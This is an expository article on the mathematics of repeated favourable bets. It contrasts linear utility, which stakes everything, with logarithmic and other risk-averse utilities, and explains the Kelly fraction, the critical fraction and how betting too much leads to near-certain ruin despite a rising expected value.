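# Linear and risk-averse utility under repeated bets: how favourable bets lead to ruin

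## Bets, expected value, utility and ruin

A favourable bet is one that makes money on average. How much to stake on each of a series of favourable bets depends on what extra money is worth to the bettor. Someone with linear utility values every dollar equally and so bets as much as possible each time. A risk-averse person values each further dollar a little less than the last and holds some money back. Over a long series, betting as much as possible almost certainly leaves the bettor with nothing, even though the average over all possible outcomes keeps rising. The problem received press coverage through Sam Bankman-Fried, who had publicly argued for something close to linear utility before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022.

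### One coin

Most of the terms can be introduced with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, with each toss independent of the others. A bet on heads pays even money, so each dollar staked earns a dollar of profit on heads and is lost on tails. The probability of winning is p, here 0.51, and the probability of losing is q = 1 − p, here 0.49.

The stake is the money bet on one toss. The bankroll, V, is all the money the bettor can stake now or later, including next month's salary if the bettor could bet it. The stake fraction, f, is the stake divided by the current bankroll. A bettor with a $1,000 bankroll who stakes $50 has a stake fraction of 0.05, or 5%.

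The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For one dollar on heads, the expected profit is 0.51 × $1 − 0.49 × $1 = $0.02, although each toss wins or loses the whole stake. The expected profit per unit staked is the edge, m, which equals p − q for an even-money bet. Here the edge is 2%, so a $100 stake has an expected profit of $2. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) shows that the total expected profit from a series of bets is the edge times the total amount the bettor expects to stake, however the stakes vary. A hundred tosses at $10 each have a total stake of $1,000 and an expected profit of $20.

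The median outcome is the result that half of all possible runs exceed. In those hundred tosses the median is 51 heads and 49 tails, which also makes $20, so here it equals the expected value. The two often differ, as with a $1 raffle ticket that has one chance in a thousand of winning $2,000. Its expected profit is $1, but its median outcome is the loss of the dollar.

### The St Petersburg game

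Mathematicians of the early eighteenth century took a gamble to be worth its expected value. The St Petersburg game, which challenged this view, goes back to a 1713 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. It is named after the journal of the St Petersburg academy, where his cousin Daniel published an answer in 1738, now best known in English as Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (translated 1954). Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 ducats if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Since the prize doubles whenever its probability halves, every possible length of game adds half a ducat to the expected value (½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 and so on), and the sum is infinite. Yet, as Nicolaus had remarked, any reasonable man would happily sell his place in the game for twenty ducats. Daniel answered that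 people should value a gain by its utility, the good it does the person who receives it, and that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what that person already owns. By this rule, the game is worth exactly 2 ducats to a man who owns nothing, about 3 to a man with ten ducats, about 4 to one with a hundred and about 6 to one with a thousand.

### Utility functions

A utility function, u(V), is a rule that gives the value an agent puts on each level of wealth. An agent who maximises expected utility works out u for every possible result of a bet, weights each by its probability, adds them up, and picks the option with the highest total. The simplest function is linear:

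u(V) = V

Here each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, so expected utility and expected money rank all bets in the same order. Bernoulli's function follows from his rule about small gains. If an increase dV in wealth V adds utility proportional to dV/V, then adding up all the small increases produces a logarithm:

u(V) = ln V

Both belong to a larger family, the functions with constant relative risk aversion:

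u(V) = (V^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) when γ is not 1, and u(V) = ln V when γ = 1

Relative risk aversion, γ, measures how fast the value of extra money falls as wealth grows. At wealth V, the next dollar is worth V^(−γ), so doubling an agent's wealth divides the value of its next dollar by 2^γ. At γ = 0, the next dollar is worth the same at any wealth, and utility is linear. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and doubling wealth halves the value of the next dollar. Constant relative risk aversion means that γ is the same at every level of wealth, so the agent stakes the same fraction of its bankroll on a given bet whether it has a thousand dollars or a million.

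An agent with a concave utility function turns down a fair bet, one with an edge of exactly zero, because losing a given sum lowers his utility more than winning it raises it. Bernoulli's example is a fair toss for 50 ducats. If a player with 100 ducats and logarithmic utility wins, his utility rises by ln(150/100) = 0.405. If he loses, it falls by ln(100/50) = 0.693. The two outcomes are equally likely, so he should refuse. His fortune with the bet is worth the same to him as a certain √(50 × 150) = 86.6 ducats, so agreeing to play would be like giving away 13.4 ducats. For a player with 200 ducats, the same toss risks a smaller share of his fortune. His fortune with the bet is worth a certain √(150 × 250) = 193.6 ducats, so he should also refuse, but playing would be like giving away only 6.4 ducats.

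The same calculation for other values of γ gives the following sums, in ducats.

| γ | Worth of the next ducat after wealth doubles (1 = no change) | Certain wealth as good as the bet, starting from 100 | Certain wealth as good as the bet, starting from 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.71 | 93.3 | 196.8 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.50 | 86.6 | 193.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 75 | 187.5 |

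Gabriel Cramer, a Geneva mathematician, proposed square-root utility for the St Petersburg game in 1728, ten years before Bernoulli's paper came out, and Bernoulli printed Cramer's letter at the end of it. Cramer took the square root of the winnings alone. Bernoulli applied his function to the player's whole fortune, which allows the same bet to be bad for one person and tolerable for another.

Logarithmic utility can also justify buying insurance that costs more than the expected loss. In Bernoulli's example, the merchant Caius is waiting for goods worth 10,000 rubles to reach Petersburg by sea, in a season when five ships in a hundred sink. His expected loss is 500 rubles, and the cheapest insurance costs 800. With logarithmic utility, he should buy it only if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo.

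Risk aversion of this sort does not rule out gambling. When the stake is tiny next to the bettor's wealth, the utility curve is almost straight over the range of possible outcomes, and Bernoulli accepted that the old rule of expected money is then approximately correct. A player with 100 ducats and logarithmic utility should bet one ducat on the 51% coin but refuse to bet 50, even though the larger bet has an expected profit of one ducat. His preferred stake lies between the two and, as a share of his wealth, is known as the Kelly fraction. Bernoulli thought a man who staked his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton", whatever the possible gain. With logarithmic utility, the player should refuse such a bet unless he is certain to win, because ln V falls without limit as V approaches zero.

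None of this determines which utility function a person should have. In his earlier *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1971), Thorp distinguishes utility functions that describe or predict how people behave from those that prescribe how to reach a stated goal, and he defends the logarithm only as a prescription. Economists who use γ to describe behaviour mostly estimate it at a little above 1 for people in rich countries, though some models need values as high as 50 to account for asset prices.

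### Utility of money and utility itself

Maximising expected utility is different from maximising expected money, though the two are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This definition does not refer to money. The scale of utility is partly arbitrary, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change any of the agent's choices.

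Expected utility is a weighted average, so every agent that maximises it is linear in its own utility. Suppose an agent with $100 and logarithmic utility can toss a fair coin that will either double its money or halve it. Its utility is equally likely to rise or fall by ln 2, so it is indifferent to the bet. An agent whose utility is linear in money would take the bet, because the average result is $125. Both agents are neutral about risk in utility, but only the second is neutral about risk in money, which is the sense of "risk-neutral" that matters for betting. Advice to always maximise expected value may refer to utility or to money, and only the money version has any implication for the size of a stake.

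The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the version of the game that philosophers now discuss, in which the player wins 2ⁿ units of utility if heads first appears on toss n. Because the prizes are in utility, the expected utility is infinite however steeply the value of extra money falls, so assuming logarithmic utility of money doesn't solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others concluded that a rational agent's utility must have an upper limit. Thorp replies that no real gamble has unlimited prizes, so the problem never arises in practice. It doesn't arise for a finite number of bets on a coin with a finite bankroll, whether or not utility has an upper limit.

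### Repeating a bet, and two meanings of ruin

A bettor can repeat a bet in two ways. In an additive series, the stake is a fixed number of dollars, say $10. In a multiplicative series, the stake is a fixed share of the current bankroll, say 10%, so it grows after a win and shrinks after a loss. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, give the example of a millionaire and a pauper. Additive changes give both the same chance of gaining $10,000, while multiplicative changes give both the same chance of gaining 1%. They consider multiplicative changes closer to how wealth usually behaves. People also seem to respond to the difference. In the experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), participants became more averse to risk when the gambles multiplied their wealth than when they added to it.

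With additive bets, the expected value is a good guide to the long run, provided the money lasts. At $10 a toss on the 51% coin, the average profit per toss settles towards 20 cents over many tosses. The danger is an early losing streak that takes the whole bankroll. If a bettor can afford n losing stakes, wins each bet with probability p above one half and never stops, the chance of ever reaching zero is (q/p)ⁿ, where q = 1 − p. Whelan (2025), in *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs*, applies this to a game with a 1% edge and stakes of 1% of the starting money, and gets a 13.5% chance of losing everything. With the 51% coin, a bettor who starts with $1,000 has a 1.8% chance of ruin at $10 a toss and a 67% chance at $100 a toss.

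That is ruin in the first sense, a bankroll of exactly zero. A bettor who always stakes a fraction below 100% cannot be ruined in this way, at least while money is infinitely divisible, since after W wins and L losses the bankroll is

V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L

where V₀ is the starting sum, and this product is never zero. (Real bets have a minimum size, so the bettor could in fact go broke; Thorp notes that the chance is negligible when the minimum is small compared with the starting bankroll.) Thorp therefore uses the word in a second sense for such bettors. They are ruined if the bankroll shrinks towards zero with probability one: name any amount, however small, and the probability that the bankroll is below it approaches certainty as the bets go on. The first kind of ruin can happen on a single toss to someone who stakes everything. The second takes time, and at no point does the bettor run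 out of money to bet with.

Multiplicative bets can cause this slower ruin even when the odds favour the bettor. Suppose a bettor starts with $1,000 and stakes 10% of the current bankroll on each toss of the 51% coin. After 100 tosses the expected bankroll is $1,221 and the median is $739. After 1,000 tosses the expected bankroll is about $7,370 and the median is $49. Peters and Gell-Mann use a more extreme case, a fair coin that raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Each toss adds 5% to expected wealth. Starting from a dollar, the expected sum after 100 tosses is about $131, but half of all runs end with roughly half a cent or less.

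They contrast this example with advice from the statisticians Chernoff and Moses, who wrote that a player who can repeat a game with a favourable expected value many times is wise to do so, because the money is bound to increase in the end. That is close to true for additive bets with a large enough bankroll. In the two multiplicative series, the money almost certainly dwindles away, even though every toss had a favourable expected value.

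## Why an agent with linear utility stakes everything

A bettor with more bets to come cannot judge a stake by the next toss alone, because that toss also determines how much money is left for later ones. The usual method is backward induction, which finds the best stake for the last bet and then works back one bet at a time.

### Working back from the last bet

Suppose a bettor can make N independent even-money bets, each with probability p > 1/2 of winning, and can stake anything from nothing to the whole bankroll each time. The bettor's utility is linear, so the aim is to maximise the expected bankroll after the last bet. Let Jₙ(V) be the highest expected final bankroll achievable with a bankroll of V and n bets left, so J₀(V) = V.

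With one bet left, a stake of s gives an expected final bankroll of

p(V + s) + q(V − s) = V + ms

Each extra dollar staked adds m = p − q dollars to expected wealth. Since m is positive, an agent with linear utility does best by staking its entire wealth V. Its expected wealth after the bet is then V + mV, which equals 2pV because q = 1 − p.

With two bets left, the bettor knows that he will stake everything on the final one, and that this will multiply whatever he then has by 2p on average. A stake of s now is therefore worth

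2p × [p(V + s) + q(V − s)] = 2p(V + ms)

This is the earlier expression times a constant, so the best stake is again the whole bankroll. The same step works for three bets, four bets and so on, which gives

Jₙ(V) = (2p)ⁿ × V

The formula is linear in V, so the later bets will multiply each dollar by the same expected factor however many dollars the bettor has. He can therefore treat every bet as if it were the last. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes a shorter argument for the same result from a post by Abram Demski. The final bankroll is the starting sum multiplied by one random factor per bet. When the factors are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, so the bettor maximises his expected final bankroll by maximising the expected value of each factor separately.

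Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, point out that a linear agent stakes everything however slightly the coin favours it. It stakes everything at a 50.01% chance of winning and nothing at 49.99%, and is indifferent between stakes at exactly 50%. The rule also extends to bets that don't pay even money. If a winning dollar earns b dollars of profit, the factor 2p becomes p(1 + b), and the agent stakes everything whenever that exceeds 1.

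### Expected wealth and the chance of having any

Someone who stakes everything on each of n bets ends with 2ⁿ times the starting sum if every bet wins and nothing otherwise. The chance of winning every bet is pⁿ, so the expected final sum is (2p)ⁿ times the starting sum. This grows with every bet, while the chance of having any money left shrinks.

| All-in bets | 51% coin: expected bankroll (start = 1) | 51% coin: chance of having anything | 60% coin: expected bankroll (start = 1) | 60% coin: chance of having anything |
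|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 1.20 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.04 | 26% | 1.44 | 36% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 6.19 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1 in 706,000 | 38.3 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 100 | 7.24 | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 82.8 million | 7 × 10⁻²³ |

With either coin, the median outcome is zero from the second bet on. The expected value comes from the few people who win every bet. If 10,000 people each start with $1,000 and stake everything on each of ten tosses of the 51% coin, on average about 12 of them win all ten and have $1,024,000 each, and everyone else has nothing. The group's total rises from $10 million to about $12.2 million on average.

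This is ruin in the strict sense, a bankroll of exactly zero, and it usually comes within two or three bets. A better coin delays it only slightly. The same arithmetic applies to the repeated 51–49 gamble that the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about, in which the stake is the whole Earth.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even money. If the wire is always right, he should bet all his money every time, doubling it with each game. If the wire is right only with probability q (written p here), betting everything still maximises his expected capital, which is (2q)ᴺ times the starting sum after N bets. Kelly thought this "would be little comfort", since the gambler would probably be broke after many bets, and would be broke with probability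 one if he never stopped.

If a game ends after N bets, Kelly wrote, whether betting everything is a mistake depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune. An agent with linear utility values a fortune of 1,024 times its starting sum exactly 1,024 times as much as the starting sum, so it prefers a one-in-840 chance of that fortune to keeping what it has.

In any finite series of bets, the all-in bettor's winning streak has a small but positive probability, and it accounts for all of the expected value. Its probability reaches zero only in an endless series, where the bettor's expected final wealth is also zero. Constantin writes that outcomes of probability zero count towards the expected value and make all-in betting come out ahead. A reader corrects this in a comment under her essay, pointing out that a set of outcomes with a total probability of zero adds nothing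 to an expected value.

### When the bets never stop

Backward induction needs a last bet to start from. Suppose there is none, and the bettor may go on for as long as he likes and keeps his money when he stops. With $100 and the 51% coin, planning to stop after ten bets has an expected value of $122. Stopping after a hundred is worth $724, and after a thousand about $40 billion. Each additional planned bet raises the expected value by 2%, so a later stopping point is always better. But a bettor who never stops will eventually lose a toss and have nothing, which is worse than the expected result of stopping at any point. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of jump a discontinuity at infinity.

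The same conflict appears when the bets are added up one by one. Calculated at the start, the expected profit is $2 on the first all-in bet, $2.04 on the second and about $2.08 on the third, and the sum grows without limit. But someone who makes every bet loses their $100 with probability one. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a set of bets in which the loss does not depend on luck. Ivan tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. His first bet pays Bill $3 if tails comes on the first toss. The second costs Bill $4 if tails comes on the first toss and pays $9 if it comes on the second. The third costs $10 if tails comes on the second toss and pays $21 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each bet has a positive expected profit. But whenever tails comes, the winning bet pays one dollar less than the next bet costs, so Bill is sure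 to lose a dollar if he takes them all. With infinitely many bets and no limit on the payoffs, the expected value of the total need not equal the sum of the expected values.

So no stopping number is best, and letting chance choose one doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bettor stakes everything on the 60% coin each time, rolls a die after each win, and stops when he rolls a six. Each possible length of game then adds 20% of his starting bankroll to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. But when he rolls a six, he has a definite sum and can still make a favourable bet. Because his utility is linear, betting again has a higher expected utility than stopping.

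Arntzenius and colleagues accept that when there is no best option, there is no single answer to what one should do. They compare this to choosing any finite length of life. If a person's utility has an upper limit, a large number of years will get close to it, so "pick a large number" is fair advice. If utility is linear in years, there is no limit to approach, and the person can only say that more years are always better. Similarly, a bettor with linear utility can say that stopping after twenty bets is better than stopping after ten, but has no reason to settle on either.

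Deciding in advance how many bets to take is not enough. Someone who plans to stop after ten wins will then find the next bet as attractive as the first. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that an agent in this position does well to bind itself in advance. They do not think an agent that lacks this ability is irrational when it goes on to lose everything, because it makes no mistake at any step and only lacks control over its later choices. A casino's closing time would also stop the betting. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, one reader imagines a bettor who avoids ruin only because time runs out, and who is annoyed about it.

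This shows that linear utility gives no usable advice when the number of bets and the supply of money are both unlimited, but it doesn't show any inconsistency in a game with a known end. Another commenter under the LessWrong post gives the example of a game limited to 100 rounds, where the linear agent would stake everything each time and stand by that choice, although it would almost certainly lose. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, makes a similar distinction in its *Summary* of Beckstead and Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. An agent that maximises an unlimited expected value accepts almost certain death in some finite cases, but at least does so consistently, while infinite cases raise further problems.

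Other utility functions can also leave an agent with no best policy. A comment on *Triple or nothing paradox* points out that the puzzle works for any utility without an upper limit, because the prizes can be stated in utility, as in the philosophers' St Petersburg game. Suppose a bettor with $100 and logarithmic utility is offered a 51% chance of squaring the bankroll and a 49% chance of being left with one dollar. Winning doubles the bettor's utility, because ln(V²) = 2 ln V, and losing cuts it to zero. The bettor should accept, and should accept again at $10,000 and at $100 million, until a loss leaves a single dollar that squaring cannot increase. The prizes have to grow absurdly fast, reaching $10 quadrillion on the third win. A linear agent has the same problem with an ordinary even-money bet, so in practice the problem mostly affects linear utility. Arntzenius and colleagues disagree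 with Arrow's conclusion that utility must have an upper limit. They think the puzzles come from infinite sets of choices and that a person with unlimited utility can still be perfectly coherent.

### Does ruin cost a linear agent its future bets?

Whether someone who only cares about expected money should hold some back depends on what the later bets are like. A common objection to the all-in rule is that they should, because a bettor with nothing cannot take the good bets that come later.

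The risk of missing future bets doesn't justify holding back if the bettor can stake any amount on them, because (2p)ⁿ × V already includes their value. For example, a bettor with $100 might be offered an all-in bet on the 51% coin, with ten more such bets to follow. If he skips the first bet and stakes everything on each of the later ones, his expected final bankroll is $121.90. If he takes the first bet and wins, he starts the later ones with $200, which raises the expected final bankroll to $243.80. He has a 51% chance of winning, so taking the first bet gives him an expected final bankroll of $124.34. Losing does forfeit the future bets, but winning doubles what he can make from them, and winning is slightly more likely.

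The reply succeeds when the later opportunity requires money but does not grow with it. Suppose that the 51% double-or-nothing bet comes first, and that afterwards anyone who still has at least $100 can collect a sure $50. A bettor with $100 who stakes everything has a 51% chance of ending with $250, an expected value of $127.50. If he abstains, he ends with $150 for certain. Staking even one dollar has an expected value of only $125.52, because losing it would take him below $100 and cost him the $50. Staking everything would match abstaining only if the first bet had a 60% chance of winning. If the later offer were instead a sure gain of 50% on whatever the bettor has, staking everything would be worth 0.51 × $300 = $153, against $150 for abstaining, and the linear agent would again bet everything.

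In the version with the fixed $50, the bettor's utility is still linear in final money. But before the end, his first $100 is worth more than his second, because only the first also gets him the $50. To make the most money on average, he should therefore act cautiously, as a risk-averse person would.

A limit on stakes has a similar effect. Suppose that a bettor with $100 can make one 51% bet of any size and will then have 1,000 tosses of the same coin at no more than a dollar each. Those tosses are worth just under $20 to someone with enough money to keep betting. Staking everything on the first bet is worth about $112, compared with nearly $120 for skipping it. A professional gambler with a small, steady edge and a table limit therefore has a good reason to avoid going broke, whatever his attitude to risk.

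In an example from Kelly's paper, a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar each week but not reinvest his winnings. A loss one week does not reduce what he can bet the next, so he has no reason to hold money back. Kelly concludes that the gambler should bet the whole dollar every time on the event with the highest expected return, and that in the long run he will almost surely get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

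### A cap on winnings

The formula (2p)ⁿ × V also assumes that someone can pay any sum. A cap on winnings makes a linear agent more careful, because a win that would exceed the cap pays less than the stake.

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time. They capped payouts at $250, but players learned of the cap only when a bet could take them to it. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, on gwern.net, uses backward induction to find the strategy with the highest expected payout for a player who knows the cap from the start.

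With one, two or three bets left, the best first stake is the full $25, because even three straight wins lead only to $200, which is below the $250 cap. The expected payouts are $30, $36 and $43.20, as the formula predicts. With four bets left, staking everything each time could lead to $400, but $150 of that would be worthless, so the expected payout is only $32.40. The best policy has an expected payout of $45.36. The program on the page stakes $10 first, but any first stake from $6.25 to $25 does equally well if the bettor plays the remaining bets correctly. With 150 bets left, the best first stake is about $3, and the expected payout is just under $220.

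The player is cautious because the cap makes extra money worth less to him once he has more than $125. With one bet left and a bankroll of up to $125, he can stake everything without going over the cap, and each further dollar adds $1.20 to his expected payout. Above $125, he can usefully stake only the gap between his bankroll and $250, and each further dollar adds 80 cents. His expected payout before the last bet is therefore a concave function of his bankroll, and it affects his earlier stakes as a concave utility function would.

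Without a cap, the expected value of Haghani and Dewey's game rises with the fraction that the player bets. They make this claim about the game they ran, which had a cap, but their own simulations suggest otherwise. A player who always bet between 10% and 20% of the bankroll reached the maximum about 95% of the time, while one who always bet 40% reached it only about 70% of the time. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* puts the best possible average for the full 300 bets at $246.61. Michael James on Money's *Investing Lessons from Gambling on Coin Flips* (2016) arrived at $246.60 by a separate exact calculation.

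*The Kelly Criterion*, a page on a Stanford University website, calls the all-in rule shocking. Every real series of bets has a cap, but a high cap does little to change the rule. A bettor with $1,000 needs 30 straight all-in wins to pass a trillion dollars. If 30 bets on the 51% coin remain and the cap is $1.1 trillion, the linear agent's best policy is still to stake everything on each bet, with about one chance in 600 million of finishing with any money.

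## A small fixed stake can also lead to ruin

One loss ruins a bettor who stakes everything. Someone who stakes a few percent of the current bankroll keeps most of it after any loss, but a long series of favourable bets can still ruin them. The bankroll grows in the long run only if the stake fraction is below a limit that depends on the edge. For the 51% coin, the limit is just under 4%. If a bettor stakes 5% on every toss, the bankroll shrinks towards zero with probability one, although each toss adds 0.1% to its expected value.

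### The growth rate

Suppose a bettor stakes the same fraction f of the current bankroll on every toss of a coin that wins with probability p. After n tosses, with W wins and L losses, the starting sum V₀ has become V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

ln(Vₙ / V₀) = W ln(1 + f) + L ln(1 − f)

Dividing by n gives the average change in the logarithm per bet. As n grows, the share of wins settles at p and the share of losses at q, so the average settles at

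g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f)

This is the growth rate, g. Half of all runs have about pn wins or more, so the median bankroll after n bets is about e^(ng) times the starting sum. Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He insisted that the logarithm has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. The growth rate therefore describes what happens to any bettor's money, including that of someone with linear utility.

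How g changes with the stake follows from its slope:

g′(f) = p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f) = (m − f) / (1 − f²)

With no stake, g is zero. The slope there is m, so a very small stake on a favourable bet always makes g positive. It keeps rising until f equals m and then falls, without limit as f approaches 1. The growth rate is therefore highest at

f* = p − q = m

This is the Kelly fraction, which is also the stake a bettor with logarithmic utility chooses. Beyond it, g crosses zero exactly once more, at the critical fraction, which generally has to be found numerically. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman credits L. Dubins and L. J. Savage with first noticing this second crossing.

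| Chance of winning | Kelly fraction | Critical fraction | Highest growth rate per bet | Bets to double the median bankroll at the Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 4.00% | 0.0002 | 3,466 |
| 53% | 6% | 11.97% | 0.0018 | 385 |
| 60% | 20% | 38.9% | 0.020 | 34 |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 61.8% | 0.057 | 12 |
| 75% | 50% | 83.9% | 0.131 | 5 |

The 53% coin is Thorp's example. He writes that a player who stakes more than about 12% of the bankroll on each toss may enjoy "the pleasure of a faster win rate" for a while, but the bankroll will eventually go to zero.

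If a gambler repeatedly bets a fixed proportion of their bankroll on a coin that wins two times in three, the bankroll will almost surely tend to infinity only if that proportion is below the critical fraction, 61.8%. Ferguson overlooks this limit in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, where he tells his students that this holds for any fixed proportion below 100%. At 70%, a run with the usual two wins for every loss multiplies the bankroll by 1.7 × 1.7 × 0.3 = 0.867 every three bets, while its expected value rises by 23% with each bet.

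### What the sign of the growth rate decides

Thorp states the long-run result as a theorem about a bettor who always stakes the same fraction of the bankroll on the same favourable coin. Each part of the theorem holds with probability one.

- If g is positive, the bankroll eventually rises above any sum you care to name and stays above it.
- If g is negative, the bankroll eventually falls below any positive sum, however small, and stays below it.
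- If g is exactly zero, the bankroll swings for ever, rising above every sum and falling below every positive sum again and again.

The first two parts follow from the law of large numbers. The logarithm of the bankroll is a sum of independent changes, one per bet, each with an average of g. The average change over the first n bets therefore converges to g with probability one. For a 5% stake on the 51% coin, g is about −0.00025, so from some point on the average stays below −0.0001. The bankroll is then less than e^(−0.0001n) times the starting sum, which goes to zero. Good luck can delay this, but its effect on the logarithm typically grows like the square root of n, while the effect of g grows in proportion to n.

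At the critical fraction itself, the law of large numbers shows only that the average change goes to zero. The sum of the changes can still move arbitrarily far from zero in either direction. Thorp corrects an author who claimed that the bankroll would settle back at its starting value.

The theorem assumes the same bet every time. In his 1971 paper, Thorp pointed out that if the bets differ, a positive growth rate on each one does not guarantee that the bankroll grows for ever. For instance, if the bettor's edge shrinks quickly enough, the growth rates can add up to a finite total while the bankroll keeps fluctuating.

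### Mean return minus half the variance

A win and a loss at the same stake fraction do not cancel out. A bettor with $1,000 who stakes 5% and wins has $1,050. If he then stakes 5% and loses, he has $997.50. One win and one loss multiply the bankroll by (1 + f)(1 − f) = 1 − f², which costs a share f² over two bets, or f²/2 per bet. The edge adds fm per bet on average. Putting the two together gives

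g ≈ fm − f²/2

The same result comes from the approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, which is good when x is small. Here x is the return on the whole bankroll from one bet. Its average is fm, and the average of its square is f². For any bet with small returns, the average square is almost the same as the variance, so the rule holds well beyond coins:

growth rate ≈ mean return − ½ × variance of return

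If a bet has a mean profit of m and a variance of s² per unit staked, staking a fraction f of the bankroll gives a growth rate of about fm − f²s²/2, where fm is the mean return on the whole bankroll and f²s² is its variance. The Kelly fraction is about m/s², and the critical fraction is about twice that. An even-money bet with a small edge has a variance close to 1. Thorp shows that this approximation becomes exact in the limit as bets become smaller and more frequent. He applies it to the stock market, where an index with a mean return of 11% a year and a standard deviation of 15% grows at 11% − ½ × 2.25%, or about 9.9% a year.

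The mean return rises in proportion to the stake, but the variance rises with its square. Doubling a small stake therefore doubles what the edge adds to long-run growth and quadruples what the swings subtract from it. Peters and Gell-Mann point out that in multiplicative bets, unlike additive ones, adding fluctuations lowers long-run growth even if the expected value is unchanged.

Staking c times the Kelly fraction gives approximately c(2 − c) times the maximum growth rate. By this formula, staking half or one and a half times the Kelly fraction gives three quarters of the maximum, and staking twice the Kelly fraction gives zero growth. The approximation gets worse as the edge grows. It puts the critical fraction, where growth is zero, at 40% for the 60% coin (the true value is 38.9%) and at 100% for the 75% coin (the true value is 83.9%).

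Even a 1% stake can be too large when a bet rarely wins. Suppose a bet pays a profit of $20 per dollar staked and has a 1% edge, so that it wins about 4.8% of the time. Its variance is about 20, because nearly all the profit comes from rare large wins. Thorp's exact formula for a bet with a profit of b dollars per dollar staked, f* = m/b, gives a Kelly fraction of 0.05%. The critical fraction is about 0.1%, so a bettor who stakes 1% has a negative growth rate, −0.0008 per bet. After 10,000 bets, the expected bankroll is 2.7 times the starting sum, but the median is about 0.03% of it.

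### The 51% coin over 10,000 tosses

The table shows what happens to bettors who start with a bankroll of 1 and stake the same fraction on each of 10,000 tosses of the 51% coin.

| Stake fraction | Growth rate per toss | Expected bankroll | Median bankroll | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 93% |
| 2% | 0.00020 | 55 | 7.4 | 84% |
| 3% | 0.00015 | 403 | 4.5 | 69% |
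| 4% | just below 0 | 2,971 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 5% | −0.00025 | 21,900 | 0.08 | 31% |
| 10% | −0.0030 | 476 million | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.13% |

The expected bankroll rises with the stake, so a linear agent would prefer each row to the one above it. The median is highest at the Kelly fraction. Stakes of 1% and 3% have the same median, but after 10,000 tosses the 3% bettor has lost money in 31% of runs, compared with 7% for the 1% bettor.

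The chances in the last column come from the central limit theorem, by which the logarithm of the bankroll is approximately normally distributed after many bets. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, give the general formula for the chance of being below any threshold. It needs only g and the variance of the change in the logarithm per bet, which for an even-money coin is

v = pq × [ln((1 + f)/(1 − f))]²

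At a 5% stake, the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth has a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 5.0 after 10,000 tosses. A bettor half a standard deviation above the mean breaks even, which takes 5,126 wins instead of the expected 5,100.

The expected bankroll of 21,900 comes from much luckier runs. About half of it comes from runs with at least 5,350 wins. These happen about once in three million tries and turn each dollar into at least $6 billion. Many runs contribute, unlike with all-in betting, but they are too rare for anyone to count on.

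Ruin comes slowly at a 5% stake. After 1,000 tosses, the median bankroll is still 78% of the starting sum and 44% of bettors are ahead, so a bettor could stake too much for a long time without noticing anything wrong. After 100,000 tosses, about 6% are ahead. After a million, only about one in four million are, even though the expected bankroll is about 10⁴³⁴ times the starting sum. Differences between reasonable stakes are also slow to appear. Thorp compares bettors who stake 2% and 3% on the same tosses of this coin. After 10,000 tosses, the 2% bettor's lead in growth is only half a standard deviation, which gives about a 69% chance of being in front. The lead takes 160,000 tosses to reach two standard deviations.

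It is less clear whether people stake more than the critical fraction. Pérez Marco (2014), in *On Pareto Theory of Circulation of Elites*, thinks most do, and uses this to explain why rich families do not stay rich. His mathematics is the same as Thorp's, but he does not measure what people stake, and supports his claim about behaviour with remarks by Keynes and others on people's appetite for risk. He also goes from claiming that people stake more than the Kelly fraction to claiming that they stake more than the critical fraction, which is about twice as high.

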